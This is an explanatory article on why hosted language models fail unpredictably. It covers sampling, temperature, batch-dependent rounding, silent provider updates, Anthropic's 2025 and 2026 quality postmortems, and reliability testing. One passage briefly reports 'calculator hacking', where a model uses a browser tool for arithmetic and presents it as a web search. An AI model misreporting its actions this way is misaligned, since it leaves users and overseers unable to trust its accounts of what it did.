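# Predicting where closed, hosted language models will fail: what empirical testing can and cannot show

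## What does it mean to predict the failures of a hosted language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and companies build them into customer-service desks, search tools and programming assistants. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and users have no copy of it. Its answers are often good but sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones rarely look different from the rest. Predicting its failures means saying in advance which requests will produce wrong answers, or how many wrong answers there will be.

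### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the mechanism with a customer-support assistant and a toy piece of text, "refund order please". Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The toy vocabulary has only four, each standing for a next step: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function then turns each score *z* into a probability:

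*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

This gives 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating, 14.2% for asking and 1.9% for denying. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next token. It repeats this hundreds of times for a long answer.

Looking up the order is the likeliest step, but more than a third of draws land on something else, and one different token early on can send the whole exchange down another path. That makes the model stochastic: identical requests can get different outputs. (A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token, and numerical details of the servers add some variation of their own.)

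### One request, from the customer to the reply

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund a lamp that arrived broken and was bought with a discount code. The shop has no language model of its own. Its software puts the message inside a much longer text that contains the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the refund policy, the customer's account history, and a list of tools the model may call, such as an order lookup or a refund. This surrounding software and its settings are called the harness. The same model can be used in very different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort and ten tools for a single model name.

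The harness sends the package to the provider's API and specifies which model to use. On the provider's side, a router directs the request, safety classifiers screen it, the model computes token probabilities, and the sampling software uses them to draw tokens. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the API. Eventually the customer reads that a refund of £40 is on its way.

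| Part of the process | Can the customer see it? | Can the shop see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The message and the final reply | Yes | Yes |
| The shop's system prompt, tools and tool results | No | Yes |
| The model name and settings in the request | Usually not | Yes |
| The provider's routing and safety classifiers | No | Only what the provider announces |
| The probabilities behind each token | No | In most cases, no |
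| The model's weights and training data | No | No |

The model in this example is hosted, meaning it runs on a provider's servers and customers reach it through an app or an API. It is also closed, because outsiders cannot inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine the scores), its training data or how the provider serves it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that API users mostly lack even the raw scores.

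Providers do disclose some of this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* links to the system prompt that the company's own apps use with the model. Routing is harder to see. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. A tester who asks Fable 5 about those topics may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this rule, but *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none whose API responses disclosed the route a request had taken.

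The model name in the shop's request may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. It may instead be an alias, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, while `chat-latest` moved to a newer model in June 2026 and again in August. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a snapshot. Even when the request names a snapshot, the provider can still change the router, classifiers and sampling software around the model.

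### What counts as a failure

Whether the lamp request went wrong depends on what the shop required. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines a failure as the system not providing the required service under the specified conditions. It distinguishes the failure itself from the procedure for judging whether one occurred, since that procedure can be mistaken. Suppose the customer paid £40 after the discount and the assistant refunds the list price of £50. A grader who reads only the conversation will probably mark it as a success, because the reply is polite and the customer is delighted.

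A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that can be described and tested for. One example is refunding the list price when the customer paid less. A description like "sometimes gets refunds wrong" is too vague to test. A failure rate is the share of attempts that go wrong on a stated set of tasks under stated settings, and it means very little without them.

Wrong refunds are a realistic example. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which could use tools and take several steps. One of their two test sets, τ-bench, simulates a customer-service desk, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on it across all the models.

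The number of failure modes that testers have found in a system is a misleading measure of its reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. By his illustrative arithmetic, repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

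### Capability and reliability

Suppose a tester sends the lamp request once and gets the correct refund. This shows that the model has the capability, meaning that it can do the task at least once in that harness. It doesn't show that the model is reliable, meaning that it would do the task every time, including for the next hundred customers.

An average score mixes lost capability with lost reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates them with an invented example of ten tasks and four attempts at each. A model that has lost capability fails four tasks on every attempt and solves the other six every time. A model that has lost reliability solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. If it succeeds on 24 of the 36 attempts at those nine tasks, both models average 60%. A user can learn which six tasks to give the first model, but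 has to check everything the second one produces.

Real models show much of the erratic pattern. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it, and scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five give only 0.36. Average consistency across tasks was low for all 15 models, the newest of which dated from mid-2026. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

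The experiment used only two test sets, one with just 26 tasks, and a single harness for each, so another harness might give different results. A high consistency score also doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Still, the finding shows that a model doing something once isn't enough to conclude that it does so regularly, which is a common inference. Researchers therefore report both the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all *k* do (pass^k).

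### Three targets of prediction

A forecast about the shop's assistant can aim at a single prompt, a kind of task or a whole deployment.

Predicting failure on a single prompt means predicting whether, for example, this customer's message about this lamp will lead to a wrong refund. This doesn't require predicting the wording of the reply. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues more generally that people often use AI because they cannot produce the output themselves, so the sensible thing to predict is whether the output will be valid. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) use the term assessor for a separate predictor that estimates a model's chance of success on a given prompt without relying on the model's answer. With a good assessor, the shop could pass risky messages to a human. Because the model is stochastic, even a perfect assessor would often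 have to give a probability rather than a yes or no.

Predicting failure for a kind of task means estimating a failure rate, such as how often refund requests of this sort go wrong. The rate helps the shop decide whether to let the assistant issue refunds at all, but it doesn't show which requests will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5%. One system's success can be predicted quite well from how winding the road is, and another's from fog. Two show no simple pattern, and perhaps no pattern at all. A passenger could therefore plan around the failures of only some of the systems.

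For a whole deployment, predicting failure means estimating how often a behaviour will turn up across millions of conversations. The shop might worry about replies that confirm a refund that never happened. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) documents a case called "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of about 35 in every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 in real use. At that rate, someone who tries a thousand typical requests has a 70% chance of never seeing it, while a service that gives a million answers will produce about 350 cases.

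A formula from traditional software reliability, which Zhao carries over to language models, shows how the targets fit together. Adapted to a stochastic model, it reads:

failure rate in use = Σₓ *P*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*), which an assessor tries to estimate, is the chance of failure on request *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the share of all requests that *x* makes up. In an invented example, the assistant gets 1% of plain refunds wrong and 20% of refunds on discounted orders. Its overall failure rate is 2.9% in a shop where a tenth of requests involve a discount and 10.5% in a shop where half of them do, even though the model and its failure modes are the same. This is why Zhao argues that reliability depends on the user as well as on the software, and why two people can honestly disagree about how good a model is.

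### Why prediction rests on testing

With ordinary software, people can also foresee failures by reading the program. If a programmer had written the refund rules by hand, a colleague could find the line that refunds the list price and know that every discounted order will be refunded incorrectly. Such a fault recurs every time the program has the same input and internal state. Reading the program can therefore reveal failures that nobody has yet observed, though it doesn't reveal all of them. Engineers have long used statistics on ordinary programs because they could not know all the faults or which inputs users would supply.

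Outsiders cannot read a closed model's weights. Access would be of limited help, because the weights are numbers that the computer multiplies and adds, and no line among them states a refund rule. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a general-purpose model has no single task that would define correct behaviour, so there is also no full specification to check the model against. No one can list all the possible outputs either, since Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of just 20 tokens.

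Even open weights, which anyone can download, do not come with a list of the model's failures. PredictaBoard, for example, includes results for 38 open-source models on two collections of questions, one of 11,383 and one of 5,761. People had to run the models and mark the answers to learn which questions each model got wrong. A researcher who has the weights can keep the version fixed, control the random draws to reproduce an answer, and inspect the model's internal activity, but still has to test the model to find out where it fails.

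Zhao insists on distinguishing debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so it favours awkward and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing samples requests as they occur in use to estimate how often the system fails. A tester who gives the shop's assistant only complicated discounts will find failure modes quickly but learn almost nothing about their frequency. Replaying a random month of customer messages gives a fair estimate of the frequency but can easily miss a rare and expensive error. One design can serve both purposes by testing awkward cases more often than they occur in use and then weighting the results to correct for this. Rare behaviour remains a problem for any method that samples ordinary use. OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model before release, and reports that its experiments are limited to behaviours that occur at least about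 once in 200,000 messages.

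## Why does the same request get different answers?

Two customers send the shop's chatbot the same message about a broken lamp. One gets a refund, and the other is asked about the order number. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the sampling software draws each token at random. The rest comes from the arithmetic on the provider's servers and remains even when the random draw is switched off.

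### The deliberate part

Temperature, written *T*, enters the softmax function as a divisor of every score:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, then at temperature 1 the first token's probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 0.73. At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. At temperature 2 the scores become 1 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.62. The first token is more likely at all three temperatures, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the chance of looking up the order is 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

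The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software usually treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding. Testers often choose temperature 0 in the hope of getting the same answer twice, but some hosted models don't let them set the temperature. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two of its four models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, could only be run at a fixed default temperature.

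Random draws can also be repeatable. The random numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. If two copies of a model compute the same probabilities and use the same seed, they draw the same first token, then the same second token, and so on. Cohere's *Predictable Outputs* offers customers a seed for this purpose but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. But this works only if both copies compute exactly the same probabilities, and on a busy server they often don't.

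### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. A machine that keeps three significant digits can therefore get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He for the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this with eight numbers that produced 102 different totals when added in 10,000 shuffled orders.

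A language model computes its scores by adding long lists of numbers, and because of rounding, the scores depend slightly on the order of addition. Even so, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice computes exactly the same scores. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit, even though the GPU's many cores were working in parallel and rounding. This is evidence against a common explanation for why the order changes, which is that whichever core finishes first gets its number added first. Some programs do work this way, but He argues that the computation of a language model's scores normally does not.

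In practice, a server never receives the same set of requests twice. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch to use the hardware efficiently, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, divide their work according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores so that neither sits idle, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests in the batch, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, and the kernel adds the numbers from left to right. The two results are mathematically equal, but rounding can make them differ.

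Traffic from other users determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The process is deterministic from the provider's side, since all the requests are inputs. A customer sees only their own request, so the result looks random to them. Servers that use processors other than GPUs have the same effect.

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch.

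### One prompt, a thousand times

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The server returned 80 different 1,000-token answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The larger group diverged repeatedly later in the text. When He used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

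This was a single prompt, and both versions of the birthplace are true. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 user requests on a small Llama model, first one at a time and then under realistic traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens in the same positions, because each token depends on the ones before it.

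Rounding errors occur at every step, but the first difference comes so late because an error changes the choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

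Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts directly. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, on four models and four types of chip. The raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. With two tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores moves the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is about 25 times as much at *p* = 0.5 as at *p* = 0.99. The fluctuations therefore have little effect when one token has nearly all the probability, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Fu and colleagues suggest that token probabilities from a single run could show how fragile an answer is. Most customers of hosted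 models can't see those probabilities, which are also useful for monitoring a model for changes.

### How far accuracy moves

Answers that differ in wording can still get the same score. To test whether scores also vary, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They repeated the test in each of three number formats. BF16, which is commonly used for language models, keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, FP16 keeps 10, and FP32 keeps 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

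| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

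Because 9.15 is the standard deviation of 12 values, the highest and lowest must be at least 17 points apart. Two people who each ran the model once, one on the best configuration and one on the worst, would have published very different results for the same model at the same temperature.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation between configurations never exceeded 1.6 points. Individual answers were just as unstable there, but gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In BF16, the first model's text differed somewhere across the configurations on nearly every problem. Averaging over repeated attempts also reduces the variation in scores. When Yuan and colleagues switched to random sampling and made 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation between configurations fell below one point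 for all four models.

These models are far smaller than the leading hosted ones, and outsiders cannot vary a provider's GPUs to repeat the experiment. However, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier tests of hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes on a task.

It is also unclear which configurations produce the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found more with small batches, and Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware at a given batch size, while Fu and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and changed the other prompts in the batch.

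### From one token to a different outcome

The two reasoning models in the table varied most. Such models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, here up to 32,768 tokens, so rounding errors can flip many more near-ties. In BF16, the first model's answers to the AIME problems began to differ after 46 tokens on average. Everything after that point can change, including the model's method, its mistakes and whether it corrects them. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations. Many changes are harmless, such as "that" replacing "the", and two different chains of reasoning often reach the same result.

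In an agent, differences can grow in a second way. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model chooses one token after another, and in the outer loop, the harness carries out actions and returns the results. In one of their examples, the model queries a database. In one run it requests customers whose status is "active", and in another it requests those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers, so the agent then works from different facts.

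The shop's assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in one run it first looks up the order and finds that the customer paid £40. In another run it first opens the product page, finds the list price of £50 and refunds that amount. Neither first step looks strange on its own, and a near-tie between two tool names could have determined which one the assistant took. The tools also add variation that fixing the seed or kernel can't remove, because the order database may have changed between the runs. To reproduce a failure, the shop would need a record of everything the model received, including the result of each tool call.

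### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some of the optimisations that make batching fast. In He's speed test, a single GPU running a small Qwen model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. He had done little to optimise the code, and others soon did better. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

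The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

CoRun leaves most of the fast kernels unchanged and controls their inputs. It processes each new prompt separately, then fills the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model generates the answers. One generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens at full speed, then check them in a fixed order and discard any that don't match. The check runs only for customers who ask for determinism.

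Other developers report even less overhead. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. *Detent* (2026), published in November, reports batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. Overhead is a much weaker objection than it was in 2025. The guarantee is still narrow, though, since CoRun's holds only while the weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs stay the same, and a provider may change any of these without customers knowing.

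### Is deterministic serving desirable?

Horace He argues that engineers shouldn't dismiss extra randomness as harmless just because models are already random. If they tolerate unexplained differences, they can't tell a rounding error from a real bug. Yuan and colleagues point out that when a tester repeats a task and reports the spread of results, that figure mixes the model's own uncertainty with noise from the hardware.

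Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides most of the information about it. A model might answer a dangerous request safely in its most likely reply but unsafely in one out of fifty sampled replies, so a tester who checks only the most likely reply will call it safe. They would rather providers aim for stable frequencies of outcomes, or for stable meaning when the wording varies, than for identical text.

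Researchers tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, using both the original questions and reworded versions, and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept on the reworded questions. With greedy decoding, Claude kept between 79% and 82%, depending on the task. With random sampling, it kept between 85% and 91%. They report the same pattern for almost every model and task.

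However, the comparison isn't a fair test of deterministic serving, because the greedy condition used one answer per question while the sampling condition used a majority vote among ten. The result shows that a vote among ten attempts is more robust than a single attempt. It isn't evidence for or against batch-invariant kernels, which would still allow such a vote.

Those kernels don't require greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode works at temperatures above 0 and accepts a seed for each request. The same prompt and seed always produce the same answer, while changing the seed produces a new draw. A tester can therefore use a thousand seeds to explore the distribution that Joshi and colleagues care about and, if one reply is dangerous, reproduce it exactly for whoever has to fix it. This answers most of their case against deterministic serving, but not their warning about judging a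 model by its single most likely answer.

The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update hasn't broken anything) and some audits. Gond and colleagues propose determinism on request for similar work, and ordinary serving for everything else. A shop whose assistant refunded too much has good reason to want an exact replay of that conversation, even if it has little reason to care whether two customers read identical sentences.

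### Repeatable errors are not foreseeable errors

Suppose the provider did all this, and the shop's assistant always gave identical replies to identical text. If it wrongly refunded £50 for the lamp once, it would do so every time, which would make the error easier to study but no less likely. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* reports failures that have little to do with chance. On one subset of its questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.00 at temperature 1 and 0.03 at temperature 0.

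The shop also wouldn't know in advance which messages lead to wrong refunds. The next customer will describe a different lamp in different words, which gives the model a new input. In the greedy results of Joshi and colleagues, Claude lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. A deterministic server would return the same answer to one message a thousand times, so the shop would still have to try other messages to find out where its assistant fails.

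## What can change behind a fixed model name?

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on several hundred refund requests in July and finds that it gets 3% of them wrong. In September, customers complain about wrong refunds far more often, although the shop hasn't changed its software or the model name it uses. The July figure may be out of date, because the provider can change almost everything behind that name.

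Abraham and Bucknall sort changes behind a fixed model name into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes the provider's system prompts, safety classifiers, routing and tools, and the amount of computation a model may spend on an answer. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API. A change in any layer is a silent update if the provider doesn't publicly link it to a named version and a date. A new safety classifier can be a silent update even when the weights stay the same.

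### The weights

A provider can train a model further and serve the new weights under the old name. Customers should expect this when the name is an alias. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, for example, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The weights behind a snapshot should stay fixed, and Anthropic promises this for its own snapshots. Anthropic advises customers who notice a difference on a stable model ID to suspect the serving infrastructure first.

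A host can also run the same weights at different levels of precision. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and computation but slightly shifts the model's scores. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq hosts the same model without disclosing the format. Of the seven hosts they examined, only Together AI published this information.

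### Filters, routes and apps

Changes to the system around a model's weights can matter as much as changes to the weights themselves. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) documents two such changes from the second half of 2026. On 1 July, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Smaller adjustments are routine. OpenAI tells developers it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.

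A provider's app adds its own system prompt, tools and filters. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. A failure in the app is therefore weak evidence about the API, and vice versa. The same problem arises when different companies sell the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't have that filter. An Azure customer could therefore see refusals that a tester with an OpenAI account never gets.

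### Three bugs in August and September 2025

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a reply saved on Simon Willison's blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file, and that the company saw nowhere drift could happen. Sixteen months later, Claude's answers did get worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the serving software, not to the model file.

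| Bug | Models affected | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with the last rollouts by 18 September |
| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

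The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first it affected only 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of misdirected requests never exceeded 0.18%. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Bedrock would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

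The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. If each message had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, 83% of ten-message conversations would include at least one misrouted message. If each conversation stayed on its first server, 16% of conversations would be misrouted throughout and the rest would be unaffected. Sticky routing is closer to the second case, so two customers could give opposite but accurate reports about the same model on the same afternoon.

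The second bug was a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips, one of the three kinds of hardware that run Claude. It put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and syntax errors into some code.

The third was in the step that selects the most likely tokens before the random draw. The software used an approximate method for speed. Some operations on the TPUs used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token could be dropped from the selection. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, losing the most likely step (looking up the order) would raise the chance of escalating the case from 20% to 56% and of denying the refund from 2% to 5%.

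Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether a debugging tool was running. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

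Anthropic's own tests missed the problems users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

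According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped to isolate the bugs. But early explanations can be incomplete. On 9 September, the log listed two bugs, both resolved, and said that the first had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the postmortem described three bugs and a peak of 16%.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its live systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of a program). His objection is fair for the third bug, because a test can check that the most likely token is still in the selection without judging the quality of Claude's answers. But that kind of test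 could also have missed a bug that comes and goes with the batch size.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

In the next episode, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect the API, so a company that used it to call the same models with its own harness would have seen no change.

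On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

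The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every turn, so that it has a record of why it made each edit. To reduce the cost of resuming a session after more than an hour's break, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have cached, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

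This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. It set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for weeks and found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and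 Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss, since it is less than one problem on a test as short as AIME'24. It is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report the size of the evaluation or how much scores usually vary between runs. The result justified removing the line, but it doesn't show how much of the users' frustration the line had caused.

The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the overall decline look broad and erratic. Outsiders could still see parts of the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. This fits Anthropic's account, though such logs can't show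 which change was responsible.

Some users also complained that Claude Code passed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. Users could see when this happened only in the detailed logs. A programmer who follows each step may notice and correct Haiku's poor work, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

### Version drift and product drift

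Facchini distinguishes two ways a test result can go out of date. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it is delivered, as with the new filter on Fable 5. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it, as Google did when it redirected requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`.

In the best-known early study of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. Facchini recounts that they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, and that OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Critics replied that some of the measured changes were in format, not ability. For example, correct code can fail a test that runs the reply exactly as delivered if the model has wrapped the code in formatting marks. This distinction affects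 what the study shows about the models' skill, but a format change still breaks customer software that expects bare code. Drift on some tasks doesn't imply drift on all of them. A later study tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found its answers largely consistent between an early and a late version.

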